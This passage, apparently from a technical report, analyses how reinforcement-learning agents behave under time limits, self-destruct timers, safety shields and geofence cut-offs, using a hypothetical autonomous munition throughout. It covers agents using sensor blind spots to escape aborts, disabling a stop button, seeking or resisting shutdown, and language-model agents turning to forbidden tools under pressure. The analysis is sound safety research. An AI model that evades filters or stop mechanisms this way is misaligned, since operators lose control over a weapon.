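In the simplest task, called Last Moment, an agent starts in state A, where it can stay for no reward or jump to state B for a reward of 1. It cannot leave state B, and it receives a reward of −1 at every later step. The total reward is −1 if the agent jumps with three steps left, 0 if it jumps with two steps left, and 1 if it jumps on the last step. An agent with a clock can learn to wait until the last step to jump. An agent without one cannot time the jump, so it does best by never jumping.

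The agent with the clock still ends up in the trap, but the episode is over before it incurs any penalty. A munition would have the same incentive if its designers counted the damage from a strike only after the flight had been scored.

Pardo and colleagues saw something similar in Hopper, a standard simulated robot with one leg that earns reward for moving forward. In episodes of 300 steps, the agent with a clock hopped along efficiently and then threw itself forward just before the end. The robot would have fallen over if the simulation had continued. The agent without a clock did not learn the dive. The result is relevant to the interceptor drone because all three agents were trained with PPO, although nobody could be hurt in the Hopper task.

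Engineers have good reasons to tell an agent how much time remains anyway. Pardo and colleagues tested PPO on 19 simulated control tasks, and on several of them it scored higher and learned more stably when its inputs included the remaining time. A clock can also make an agent more restrained. In a small grid with two goals, three steps per episode and a penalty for every move, the agent with a clock stayed where it was when it had no time to reach either goal, while the agent without one set off for the nearest goal regardless. A munition with a clock could likewise learn not to begin an attack it has no time to finish.

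### One slot to go

In another of the tasks, Queue of Cars, the agent drives a car stuck in a slow queue, nine slots from its exit. It earns 1 point for reaching the exit and nothing otherwise. Staying in the queue is safe and moves the car forward one slot half the time. Overtaking moves it forward with probability 0.8, but with probability 0.1 it hits oncoming traffic, which ends the episode. Pardo and colleagues found that PPO with a clock learned to adapt its choice to the remaining time and its distance from the exit. Without a clock, PPO learned worse mixtures of the two actions, which varied with the random seed.

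The reason is easiest to see with one slot to go. The paper does not specify what happens in the remaining tenth of overtaking attempts, so assume that the car stays where it is. With one step left, waiting succeeds with probability 0.5 and overtaking with probability 0.8. With two steps left, the agent can wait first and overtake later if it has to, which gives

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.90

Overtaking first gives 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.88, because a crash now also throws away the second chance. Repeating the calculation for longer deadlines gives these figures:

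| Steps left | Waiting first | Overtaking first | Chance of a crash under the better plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.800 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.900 | 0.880 | 5% |
| 3 | 0.950 | 0.890 | 2.5% |
| 4 | 0.975 | 0.895 | 1.25% |

The agent waits until the last step and then risks a crash by trying to advance, because a crash forfeits only the reward the agent could still have earned, and on the last step there is none. In general, waiting is better as long as the agent's chances after a failed attempt to advance are above 0.75.

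The agent starts rushing earlier when it has farther to go. With two slots to go, the same calculation favours overtaking once three steps remain, and with three slots to go, once four remain. A tester who watched only the early part of each run, or only runs with plenty of time, would see careful driving.

### Hiding the clock

If the agent rushes because it can see the end coming, designers might make the end unpredictable. Suppose the abort fires after each step with a fixed probability h. The agent's situation is then the same at every step, so it should either always wait or always overtake. With one slot to go, the two plans are worth

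waiting: 0.5 / (1 − 0.5(1 − h))

overtaking: 0.8 / (1 − 0.1(1 − h))

The values are equal at h = 1/7, where both are 0.875. Overtaking has the higher value for any larger h, meaning any timer that lasts less than seven steps on average.

A random timer therefore replaces the final rush with a constant level of impatience. This may be harmless or much worse, depending on how long the timer lasts. Designers can also keep the timer fixed and hide it from the agent. The table compares these options with one slot to go. For agents without a clock, it uses the better of always waiting and always overtaking.

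| Timer | Plan | Reaches the exit | Crashes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 steps, visible | Wait, then overtake on the last step | 98.8% | 0.6% |
| 5 steps, hidden | Always wait | 96.9% | 0% |
| Random, 5 steps on average | Always overtake | 87.0% | 10.9% |
| Random, 10 steps on average | Always wait | 90.9% | 0% |

Crashes are about 17 times as common with a random timer averaging five steps as with a visible timer. Hiding a fixed timer looks like the better choice, though slightly fewer missions are completed. But a learner may not find the best plan without a clock, as the scattered results in Queue of Cars show. It may also find a substitute for the clock. Pardo and colleagues note that other inputs, such as distance travelled, can reveal the time, and that networks with memory can partly make up for a missing clock. On a munition, battery voltage might also reveal the time.

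*Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) explains that an agent facing a known, constant risk of being stopped should discount future rewards by a factor γ equal to its chance of surviving each step. The interceptor's discount factor of 0.999, at fifty steps a second, therefore has the same effect on its incentives as a self-destruct that fires at random after 20 seconds on average. At the earlier setting of 0.99, the average would be two seconds. Discounting can therefore make a controller rush even without a timer, so a designer worried about rushing should check the discount factor too.

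The equivalence holds only for exogenous triggers. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) points out that a single discount factor may misrepresent the risk when termination depends on states or actions, as it does with a fence.

The agent may also not know how risky its timer is. Fedus and colleagues consider a case where the risk per unit time differs between episodes, with low risks more common than high ones. The chance of surviving to time t is then 1/(1 + kt), where k is the average risk. The risk the agent should expect at time t is k/(1 + kt), which falls as the episode goes on because an agent that has lasted this long has probably drawn a low-risk timer. A munition trained with such timers would favor immediate reward most strongly just after launch, when it has seen least of the area below.

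### Training past the limit

Many tasks have time limits only because researchers want to restart the simulator often and show the agent a variety of situations. For these tasks, Pardo and colleagues propose partial-episode bootstrapping, which trains the agent as if the task continued after the limit. Bootstrapping means using the learner's own estimate of future value in place of rewards it has not observed. The learner treats running out of time as a truncation, as Pronovost and colleagues did with emergency stops, and treats only an ending that belongs to the task, such as a robot's fall, as a termination. On Hopper, an agent trained in 200-step episodes learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours, without diving at the end.

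Truncation suits a timer better than it suits a fence that always works, because nothing in the outside world changes when a timer runs out. The learner will have met similar situations in the middle of other episodes, so it can base its estimate of what follows on experience. Pardo and colleagues advise varying the starting states to make sure the learner meets such situations.

This treatment has become routine. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes bootstrapping at time limits, but not at true endings, as standard practice for off-policy learners, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the distinction the most consequential implementation detail in the field. The built-in time limit in *Gymnasium*, a widely used software library (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), reports truncation by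 default. If the learning algorithm then bootstraps at truncation, a simulated time limit gives a controller no more reason to hurry at the end than training without a timer would.

An agent trained to ignore the time limit does worse when the limit is real. In Queue of Cars, such an agent always waits, provided it discounts only lightly. With one slot and one step left, it succeeds half the time, while the reckless agent succeeds 80 percent of the time. From the starting position, with 18 steps available, the waiting agent would reach the exit on about 59 percent of runs. In the grid with two goals, the agent trained to ignore the limit always headed for the more valuable goal, even when it could not get there in time.

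Towers and colleagues describe a racing car that must finish a set number of laps. If the finish is a true ending, the car can cross the line in a way that would make it crash a moment later. If the finish is a truncation, the agent drives as if the race continued, which is slower but safer. That trade might be attractive for a weapon. The timer would abort some of the military's attacks, but the controller would not fly differently as the deadline approached.

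### Thinking time and language-model agents

Later experiments have tested agents that decide how much care to take under a deadline. In *Engagement Process* (2026), an agent chooses among five ways of working out its answer, with the more accurate ones taking longer. An agent trained as if thinking took no time overused the slowest mode and missed deadlines. One trained with thinking time counted used that mode only 21.2 percent of the time, never ran out of time, and succeeded more often. On a munition, the slowest mode might be the one that can distinguish a tank from a bus, and whether skipping it is an improvement depends on how heavily the score penalizes mistakes.

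*R2L* (2025) reports the same kind of shift in route planning. The learned policy took the most direct and time-efficient route when little time was left, and prioritized reliability when it had more time.

Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, prove a more general result about an agent whose budget rises and falls with its rewards and who must stop when the budget reaches zero. If a loss exceeds the budget, the agent bears only part of it. When the budget and the remaining time are both small enough, the best policy is to pick the action with the greatest upside, however bad its downside. With a long future ahead, an agent on a small budget tends to avoid risk instead, because being stopped would forfeit a lot of future reward.

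Jarne Ornia and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which a player holding $1 chooses each round between a silver coin, which always pays $1, and a golden coin, which wins or loses $10 with equal probability. A player who runs out of money is out of the game. Over three rounds, starting with the golden coin gives an expected final sum of $6.88, against $6.50 for silver. Over ten rounds, silver is the better start. Three reasoning models from early 2025 chose gold in the short game and silver in the long one. When prompted to answer quickly, all three chose silver in the short game as well. The researchers present these trials as an illustration, not as statistical evidence. Still, the models had no training on this game, so a language-model agent could work out from a description of the rules that gambling is better when few rounds remain.

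Larger tests on language models mix deadlines with other kinds of pressure. In *PropensityBench*, Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) gave twelve models a task with a safe tool that always failed and a forbidden tool that worked. They then sent the models messages that applied increasing pressure, using deadlines and five other kinds of pressure. On average, the models used the forbidden tool in 18.6 percent of scenarios without pressure and 46.9 percent with it. Part of that increase may come from having more turns to try the tool, since runs under pressure allowed up to 156 turns and runs without it only 12. But many models switched to the forbidden tool immediately after a pressure message, which the extra turns would not explain.

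In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, Jiang and Tang (2026) gave agents tasks in which the obvious way to succeed broke a safety rule, such as reaching Tokyo by nine in the morning without flying. Under high pressure, the share of rules that GPT-4o followed fell from 71 to 55 percent, while its task success rate rose from 61 to 69 percent. They then separated the agent's planning component from the signals of urgency, which resembles hiding the clock. This reduced the drop in rule-following from 22 percentage points to about 13 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only from 17 to 15 for GPT-4o.

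### What a self-destruct timer might cut short

None of these experiments involved a weapon, so applying their results to a self-destruct timer requires inference. A munition would be most likely to skip steps that take time without adding hits, such as making a second pass to identify a vehicle, waiting for civilians to leave, or asking an operator to confirm. If its score counts only hits, it has little reason to take these steps, with or without a timer. The timer matters most when the score rewards care, but too little to make up for the time it takes.

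Take an invented case in which a hit is worth 1, harming bystanders costs a penalty c, and bystanders near the target have an even chance of leaving in any given minute. If c is 0.6, striking now is worth 0.4. Waiting one minute and then striking whatever happens is worth

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7

so the munition waits. Without a timer it would go on waiting until the bystanders had gone. With one, it reaches a last minute in which the choice is between 0.4 for striking and 0 for self-destruction, and it strikes. The timer has turned a patient munition into one that harms bystanders whenever they stay too long.

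The most direct remedy is a larger penalty for wrongful engagement. In this case, any c above 1 would make the munition let the timer expire. When harm is uncertain, the penalty has to be larger. If the munition assigns a 60 percent probability to a vehicle being a tank, its expected gain from striking is 0.6 − 0.4c, so c must exceed 1.5 to prevent the strike. In Queue of Cars, where overtaking causes a crash one time in ten, the penalty must exceed 3 to keep the agent waiting on the last step.

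The agent also has to receive the penalty. If the simulator ends the episode before applying it, the munition is in the same position as the agent in Last Moment. Jarne Ornia and colleagues show that larger penalties have no effect once they exceed what the agent has left to lose, and conclude that in such cases the designer has to reward a safe alternative. Applying the full penalty at the moment of the strike, with no lower limit on the score, would avoid both problems.

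One safe alternative is for the munition to return unused. If returning earns credit u, the munition holds back from the strike near bystanders when c + u is greater than 1, so a credit of 0.5 would be enough with the penalty of 0.6. Too large a credit makes the munition give up useful attacks as well. At 0.5, it forgoes every attack with less than an even chance of success. The credit works only for munitions that can land and be recovered. It also creates an earlier deadline, the last moment when the munition has enough time and battery to get back.

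Designers could instead set a cut-off time for starting an attack. By itself, this may only make the agent rush earlier. Suppose a rule forbids overtaking on the last step in Queue of Cars. With one slot and two steps to go, waiting is now worth 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 and overtaking 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.85, so the agent overtakes one step earlier. It is also more likely to still be in the queue at that point, and for any deadline of two steps or more the rule doubles the chance of a crash. A cut-off would help more if it were absent from the controller's training, or if a separate device kept the warhead from arming until identification had run for its full length. Designers could then set the cut-off early enough to leave time for every check.

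*Timely Machine* (2026) takes the opposite approach with language models, rewarding them for using the time they have. A model receives nothing if it finishes late, but if it succeeds in time it receives a bonus proportional to sin(πt/2T), where t is the time used and T is the limit. Finishing at half time earns 71 percent of the maximum bonus and finishing at nine-tenths earns 99 percent, so the model gains little by running even closer to the limit. But the bonus rises with the time used, whatever the model does with that time. A munition could collect it by circling for ten minutes and then attacking the first vehicle it saw.

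A longer timer would also reduce the pressure. With one slot to go in Queue of Cars, each extra step halves the chance of a crash. But a designer may not be free to extend a timer that was set to meet a legal limit on how long the weapon may operate. Each added minute also keeps a live weapon in the air over anyone below.

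## Safety filters and the agents trained behind them

A self-destruct timer or a geofence cut-off ends the mission, and with it all the reward the agent could still have earned. A safety filter takes away much less. It checks each action the controller proposes, replaces the unsafe ones and lets the mission go on. At a fence, a cut-off would stop the motors, whereas a filter would turn the aircraft around. (A timer has no such alternative, because there is no unsafe action to replace when time runs out.)

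An agent that loses little when a safety filter corrects it has little reason to avoid correction, but also little reason to avoid danger. Agents trained behind such a filter often come to depend on it.

### How a filter decides what to replace

A filter has to act while there is still time to avoid the danger. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a hot water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Up to 2 litres a second flow in while the valve is open, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. Opening it can therefore add up to 6 litres before the controller can close it, so the filter, called a shield, refuses to open the valve above 93 litres.

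The shield gets this limit from a calculation, not from experience. An engineer writes the safety rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "the level is always below 100", and supplies a simplified model of how the tank can behave. An algorithm then treats the problem as a game in which the tank always does the worst thing the model permits. It finds every state from which the shield can keep the rule forever, and the shield allows only actions that are certain to keep the tank in those states. A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses, or replace an unsafe choice with a safe one afterwards. Replacement also works on a frozen policy, even if the policy has no information about the shield.

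Other filters differ in what they substitute for an unsafe action. A simplex filter hands control to a simple backup controller whenever the proposed action would take the system out of the safe states. A smallest-correction filter looks for the safe action closest to the proposed one. Either kind can be explicit, using a set of safe states that engineers worked out in advance, or implicit, simulating the backup controller to check whether it could still keep the system safe.

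All these guarantees depend on a model. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the model must cover everything about the system and its surroundings that matters for safety, and that the method does not apply without such a model.

If the tank ever does something the model rules out, the shield counts as having won the game and permits every action from then on. On a munition, a gust stronger than the modelled maximum could cause this at the fence. So could any manoeuvre that produced an impossible sensor reading, which would let an agent escape the shield without tampering with it. An engineer could guard against this by making a hardwired abort fire whenever the readings contradict the model.

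Some newer shields use estimated risks. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the shield computes the risk of each action in each state, and agents trained behind it rarely slipped into lava in a grid world. An agent without a shield learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept slipping throughout training, even though it lost a point each time. The shield in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is not fully hardwired, because it keeps learning from data the agent gathers, and the agent's choices affect that data.

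### Agents that depend on the filter

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) ran the largest test of whether agents trained with a safety filter come to depend on it. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, co-written by researchers at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, they trained 880 agents, using ten random seeds for each of 88 settings, and tested every agent with the filter on and off.

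Their main task was docking. A simulated spacecraft starts 100 to 150 metres from another and has to come within 20 metres of it at no more than 0.2 metres a second. The filter enforces a speed limit that falls as the two get closer. These are the results in two dimensions for agents trained with PPO, the algorithm that the interceptor drone uses:

| Filter | Penalty for interventions | Docked, filter on | Docked, filter off | Interventions per run, filter on | Steps over the limit per run, filter off |
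| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explicit simplex | No | 85% | 83% | 242 | 155 |
| Explicit simplex | Yes | 88% | 89% | 1 | 1 |
| Implicit simplex | No | 92% | 34% | 137 | 148 |
| Implicit simplex | Yes | 73% | 46% | 108 | 148 |
| Explicit smallest correction | No | 96% | 23% | 288 | 127 |
| Explicit smallest correction | Yes | 93% | 80% | 199 | 153 |
| Implicit smallest correction | No | 96% | 19% | 290 | 115 |
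| Implicit smallest correction | Yes | 95% | 77% | 205 | 156 |

Agents trained without a penalty behind three of the four filters docked nearly every time with the filter on and failed most of the time with it off. The unpenalised agents behind the fourth, the explicit simplex filter, also depended on it, though a test that measured only mission success would have missed this. The filter overrode them on 242 of the 349 steps in an average run, and without it they broke the speed limit on about two steps in three.

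The penalty had very uneven effects, possibly because of its size. Each intervention subtracted 0.001 points, while docking earned 1 point. Behind the implicit simplex filter, 137 interventions would have subtracted only 0.14 points, so the agents had little to gain by changing. Behind the explicit simplex filter, the scores suggest that agents also lost at least 0.1 points for each step over the speed limit, which would explain why interventions fell from 242 to 1. Hamilton and colleagues left the effect of the penalty's size to future work.

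In the three-dimensional docking task, the penalised agents trained behind the implicit simplex filter showed no dependence on it. They docked 89 percent of the time with the filter and 92 percent without it. Unpenalised agents did badly either way, docking 50 percent of the time with the filter and 44 percent without it.

Small differences between these groups mean little. The study also trained four groups of agents, one for each type of filter, with no filter but a penalty for breaking the limit. In two dimensions, these groups docked between 68 and 93 percent of the time with the filter off. The drop from 92 to 34 percent is stronger evidence because it compares the same agents in two conditions. Even so, Hamilton and colleagues conclude only that agents "sometimes" become dependent on the filter, and that this is partly due to the random seed they start from.

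In a simpler task, balancing a pendulum, an agent trained with PPO on its own proposed actions did not come to depend on the filter. By the end of training the filter never intervened, because a well-balanced pendulum stays far from the limit. In docking, discounting makes earlier arrival worth more, which pushes the agent against the speed limit. A munition would resemble the pendulum if all its targets lay deep inside the fence, and the spacecraft if it had targets near or beyond the fence.

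Recording the filter's action in place of the agent's own did not help PPO. Agents trained this way almost never succeeded at two-dimensional docking, and on the pendulum they lasted an average of 65 out of 200 steps once the filter was off. Recording the filter's action does keep Q-learning from learning about interruptions, but engineers cannot assume that it will help with other algorithms.

### How large a penalty has to be

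Suppose a filter limits how sharply an aircraft may turn towards a fence. The agent flying it earns the same reward for proposing a turn slightly over the limit as for one far over it, because the aircraft makes the same permitted turn in both cases. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. The agent gets no signal that one proposal was worse than the other, and has no reason to stop making either. The usual remedy is a penalty that grows with the size of the filter's correction.

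Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) varied such a penalty in *Safety Filtering While Training*. They used PPO to train a simulated drone to fly a figure of eight that extended slightly beyond the permitted area, so the task pushed the drone against the limit. The penalty was the squared correction multiplied by a weight. The highest possible score was 250.

| Training | Score with filter | Score without filter |
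| --- | --- | --- |
| No filter, no penalty | 200 | 222 |
| Filter, weight 0.1 | 213 | 11 |
| Filter, weight 1 | 214 | 31 |
| Filter, weight 10 | 211 | 211 |
| Filter, weight 100 | 202 | 202 |

This confirms the same dependence in a different vehicle with a different filter, and adds the missing comparison of penalty weights. At small weights the drone was nearly useless without its filter, while at a weight of 10 it did as well on average without the filter as with it. But the best score with the filter came at a weight of 1. An engineer who tuned the weight with the filter working would therefore choose a controller whose performance collapses when the filter fails.

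Even the drones with heavy penalties broke some limits once the filter was off. Equal scores with the filter on and off show that a controller can do its task without the filter, but not that it is safe without it.

Penalties can also lower performance. In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' grid worlds, only an agent that ranked three actions at a time and received no penalty for corrections found the shortest route. The penalised agents took longer ones. For this drone, raising the penalty weight from 1 to 100 lowered the score by about 5 percent.

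### Agents that seek an early end

In the pendulum task, Hamilton and colleagues had to guard against the agent learning to trigger the shutdown, the opposite of shutdown avoidance. The usual reward is zero for a perfectly upright, motionless pendulum and negative otherwise. Their runs ended when the pendulum leaned more than 1 radian. An agent that held it half a radian off vertical would lose about 0.25 points a step, or 50 over a full run of 200 steps. If the agent let go, the pendulum would pass the limit in seven steps, and the agent would lose about 7 points in total. An agent that has not yet learned to balance well can therefore improve its score by ending the run early.

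They added 5 points to the reward for every step. Holding the pendulum half a radian off vertical now earns about 950 points, and letting it fall earns about 30. The change removes the agent's reason to end the run early but, like an alive bonus, gives it a reason to avoid being stopped. A filter that keeps the pendulum up avoids both problems because the run never ends early.

### What a perfect filter guarantees

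*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a good enough filter does not reduce the agent's performance in the long run. The theorem assumes a set of failure states that the agent must never enter. In some other states, failure can no longer be avoided, as when a car is too close to a cliff to brake in time. The remaining states form the largest set within which some policy can stay safe forever, and an action is safe if it is certain to keep the system in that set.

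Write φ(s, a) for the action that comes out of the filter when the agent proposes a in state s. A perfect filter has two properties:

- φ(s, a) is always a safe action.
- If a is already safe, φ(s, a) = a.

The proof turns on the fact that the actions that can come out of such a filter are exactly the safe ones. If Q(s, a) is the value of carrying out action a, then

max over all a of Q(s, φ(s, a)) = max over safe a of Q(s, a)

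In every state, an agent behind the filter (left side) can achieve as much as the best safe agent (right side), so the two tasks have the same optimal value. An algorithm that converges on ordinary tasks of this kind will also converge behind the filter, without ever entering a failure state while it learns.

The theorem assumes that every run starts in the safe set, that rewards are bounded, that neither the environment nor the filter changes over time, and that a perfect filter exists. The last condition is the hardest to meet. Oh and colleagues tested two approximations on a simulated car that had to stay clear of walls or pillars. One filter simulated each proposed action followed by a fallback manoeuvre, and approved the action only if the car could still reach a safe stop. It allowed no violations in any of five training runs on either task. The other filter relied on a neural network's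 estimate of safety and allowed some violations, though fewer than when the only safeguard was ending the run at a violation. With either filter, the car scored at least as well as it did without one.

A fixed-wing munition cannot stop in mid-air, so its filter would need another safe state to fall back on, such as circling well inside the fence.

The theorem does not guarantee anything about the actions the agent proposes. A reckless proposal is also optimal if the filter happens to turn it into the best safe action. The agent can therefore depend on the filter without contradicting the theorem, so Oh and colleagues advise using the same filter in deployment as in training.

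### When the filter guards a reading

Someone has to define failure, and Oh and colleagues do so with a margin function g(s) that is negative in failure states. In their tests, g was the distance to the nearest obstacle minus 2 centimetres. On a munition, g would be the distance to the fence according to a position reading, so the failure states would be those where the reading is outside the fence, whatever the aircraft's true position.

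Applied to that definition, the theorem still holds. Training brings the agent ever closer to the best policy among all those that keep the reading inside. If a blind spot offers a better route to the target, the best policy uses it. The better the filter and the learning algorithm, the more reliably the agent finds and uses the gap, provided that the training simulation contains it. (Strictly, this needs an error that stays the same from flight to flight. If the reading jumps about at random, no filter can be perfect even for the reading.)

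The gap is also more attractive under a filter than under a self-destruct. In the three-route example, suppose a filter replaces the self-destruct and turns the munition back when it detects a crossing. The munition then flies the interior route, with the usual 0.80 chance of a hit.

| Route | Value if the device destroys the munition | Value if the device turns it back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct | 0.63 | 0.87 |
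| Interior | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Blind spot | 0.862 | 0.878 |

With self-destruction, the agent gave up the blind spot once the sensor caught one crossing in eleven. With a filter, it keeps using the blind spot unless the sensor catches every crossing, because being turned back leaves it no worse off than staying inside. In practice, being turned back would use up time and battery. If that cut the later chance of a hit to 0.50, the direct route would fall to 0.78, below the interior route, but the blind spot would still be worth 0.872.

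A filter therefore weakens the agent's incentive to avoid being stopped by also weakening the deterrent against unsafe actions. This tradeoff is good only if the filter has no gaps.

Penalising the agent for interventions restores some of the deterrent but, as with aborts, only for crossings the device detects. The blind spot remains the agent's best route until the penalty for an intervention is nearly four times the penalty for a hit.

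### Training with or without the filter

A controller trained without a filter or a penalty for violations learns to do the task in ways the filter will not allow, and it keeps proposing those actions once the filter is on. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues describe the resulting "chattering", in which the controller repeatedly pushes at the limit and the filter pushes back. On a real drone, a controller trained this way scored 264 out of a possible 375, while one trained with the filter and a penalty weight of 1 scored 316. *FAITH* (2026) also reports lower returns when the policy has not adapted to the filter by training through it.

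An agent trained with a safety filter but no penalty for triggering it learns to rely on the filter. With a large enough penalty, it learns to avoid triggering the filter instead. The penalty is the right choice when the filter matches the danger. When the filter misses some dangers, the penalty also gives the agent the most reason to look for those gaps, because the agent is penalized only when the filter catches it.

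An engineer can avoid this by training the controller with penalties for true violations and adding the filter only in service, so that the controller never learns which violations the filter misses. This is similar to ending simulated flights at the true boundary. Hamilton and colleagues found that training with penalties for violations and no filter was the most effective of their set-ups overall, judged by how the agents performed with the filter off. For the simulated drone, the best controller trained this way scored 210 with the filter on, about 2 percent below the best controller trained with the filter.

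Leaving the filter out of training hurts performance much more when the agent faces an opponent. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, trained simulated four-legged robots to race each other to opposite ends of a small field. A robot lost at once if it fell, left the field or caused a collision. Robots trained with the filter won 76.5 percent of their games and stayed safe in 90 percent. Robots trained with penalties for violations and given the filter only afterwards stayed safe in 89 percent of games but won only 53.5 percent. Adding a filter to robots that had learned from termination alone raised their safety rate from 84 to 88 percent but lowered their win rate from 56 to 51 percent.

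Wu and colleagues explain that the robots trained without the filter kept proposing unsafe moves, so it interrupted them too often. The robots trained with it could rely on it to brake or steady them, and they learned feints and sudden turns earlier. Chasing a vehicle that tries to escape is more like this game than like following a figure of eight. The makers of a munition built for such a chase would therefore be under pressure to train it with the filter in place, which would also expose it to the filter's gaps.

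### A filter in front of a geofence cut-off

An engineer could use both devices, with a filter that turns the munition at an inner line and a cut-off that stops the motors at an outer one. If the filter works throughout training, the munition never reaches the outer line, so it never learns that the cut-off ends its reward and has no reason to avoid the cut-off. This is roughly what happened in Oh and colleagues' tests, where hitting a wall would have ended the run but the stricter filter never let the car reach one.

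The two lines have to be far apart. An aircraft flying at 50 metres a second that can accelerate sideways at 20 metres per second squared turns in a circle with a radius of

50² / 20 = 125 metres

so it needs 125 metres to turn parallel to a fence that it approaches head-on. If the filter takes half a second to act, that adds 25 metres. If the position reading can be 30 metres wrong, the filter's line has to lie 180 metres inside the cut-off. In a square area 2 kilometres on a side, such a belt covers about a third of the ground. Targets in the belt become hard or impossible to reach, which raises the value of any gap in the filter.

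Planning for typical model errors instead of the worst ones lets a safety filter leave the agent more room to move. For their real drone, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured a largest model error of 0.127 but set the filter's allowance at 0.052, the average error plus three standard deviations, because the largest values were outliers. That is reasonable if outliers occur at random, but if particular places or manoeuvres produce them, an agent rewarded for crossing the safety limit can learn to cause them.

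Separate sensors matter more than the exact width of the belt. If the filter and the cut-off share one receiver, the same error moves both lines outwards and neither device detects a problem. If the cut-off had its own accurate sensor, it would trigger when a munition crossed the outer line through the filter's blind spot. In the three-route example, the cut-off would need to catch only one in eleven of the crossings the filter misses to make the interior route the better choice again.

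The agent can learn this only if the cut-off sometimes fires in training. The simulator therefore has to give the two devices different errors, so that some simulated munitions get past the filter and are destroyed. That brings back an incentive to avoid the cut-off, but where the cut-off's sensor is accurate, the agent avoids it by staying inside the fence.

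## Agents designed not to mind being stopped

A safety filter reduces the agent's reward less than a cut-off does, and some researchers have tried to design agents that lose no reward when they are stopped. Such an agent has an off-switch incentive of zero, so it has no reason to fly through a blind spot to escape an abort.

### Paying the agent for being stopped

The earliest of these designs is utility indifference, which Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2010 and Soares and colleagues took up in *Corrigibility* (2015). *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a correcting term in the agent's utility function, which varies so that shutting down always has the same expected utility as continuing. In effect, the designer gives the agent, at the abort, the reward it still expected to get.

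In the three-route example, this added reward has the same effect as recording the abort as a changed action. The values return to 0.90 for the direct route, 0.88 for the blind spot and 0.80 for the interior. The agent therefore flies the direct route, the abort destroys 30 of every 100 munitions, and safety depends entirely on the trigger.

The payment also reduces the number of hits. Only 63 of the 100 munitions hit their targets, compared with 80 if the sensor were good enough to keep an agent on the interior route without the payment.

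The size of the reward for being aborted also matters. Suppose the designer gives the munition a fixed reward at every abort, and the munition has a fourth option of flying back and forth across the fence until the abort fires.

| Payment | Direct | Interior | Blind spot | Seeking the abort | Best choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.862 | 0 | Blind spot |
| 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.872 | 0.50 | Blind spot |
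| 0.85 | 0.885 | 0.80 | 0.879 | 0.85 | Direct |
| 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.882 | 1.00 | Seeking the abort |

Below 0.83 the agent uses the blind spot to avoid the abort, and above 0.90 it tries to set the abort off. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an extreme case of the second problem, in which an agent gets zero reward at shutdown and negative rewards everywhere else, so it shuts itself down as soon as it can.

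Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, calls the point of balance a knife edge because any small improvement in the longer mission gives the agent a reason to resist shutdown, and any small improvement in the shorter one gives it a reason to seek shutdown. Riedl and Harrison (2017), in *Enter the Matrix*, add that the designer has to attach the reward to the right states as well as set the right amount.

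Truncation provides a version of this reward during training, based on the learner's own estimate of the reward that would have followed. If that estimate were too high along one stretch of fence, the munition would learn to go there and be destroyed.

### Carrying on in a simulation

Riedl and Harrison let the agent keep working during an interruption, so they didn't have to calculate a compensating reward. When an operator presses their modified stop button, the agent starts receiving data from a simulated copy of its surroundings, and its commands move a simulated body. Meanwhile, the operator steers the real robot out of danger. The agent's data contain no loss of reward, so it learns nothing from the interruption.

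Returning to reality could still reduce the agent's reward, because the operator may have left the robot far from its work. Riedl and Harrison therefore run two copies of the agent for a while. One copy, which has stopped learning, steers the real robot back toward its work, while the other continues to learn and collect reward in the simulation. The learning copy takes over the real robot only when the robot reaches a state that gives the highest reward the agent has ever received.

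They tested this with a Q-learning agent on a small grid. The agent earned 10 points for each step in a work cell and lost 1 for each step elsewhere. A simulated person walked a circuit, pressed the button in passing and moved the agent away from its work.

| Set-up | Total reward the agent recorded | Disabled the button |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No interruptions | 9,967 | No |
| Interruptions only after training | 5,655 | No |
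| Interruptions during training | 9,945 | Yes |
| Virtual continuation | 9,967 | No |
| Virtual continuation with an abrupt return | 9,758 | No |

The second row supports adding an abort only after training. That agent lost 43 percent of its reward to 50 button presses and never touched the button. The third row looks odd, since interruptions aren't supposed to affect Q-learning. The program probably recorded the forced moves as events that happened to the agent rather than as its own actions, in which case the proof doesn't apply.

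The abrupt return was fragile. When Riedl and Harrison moved the button by one cell and stopped penalizing steps outside the work cell, the agent with the abrupt return disabled the button every time, while the agent with the two-copy return did not.

Their main worry is the quality of the simulation. The agent can learn to associate the button with a loss if the task is harder in the simulation, or to get itself stopped if the task is easier there. Making an exact copy is trivial for a grid but not for a battlefield. They also did not prove that the method works in every environment.

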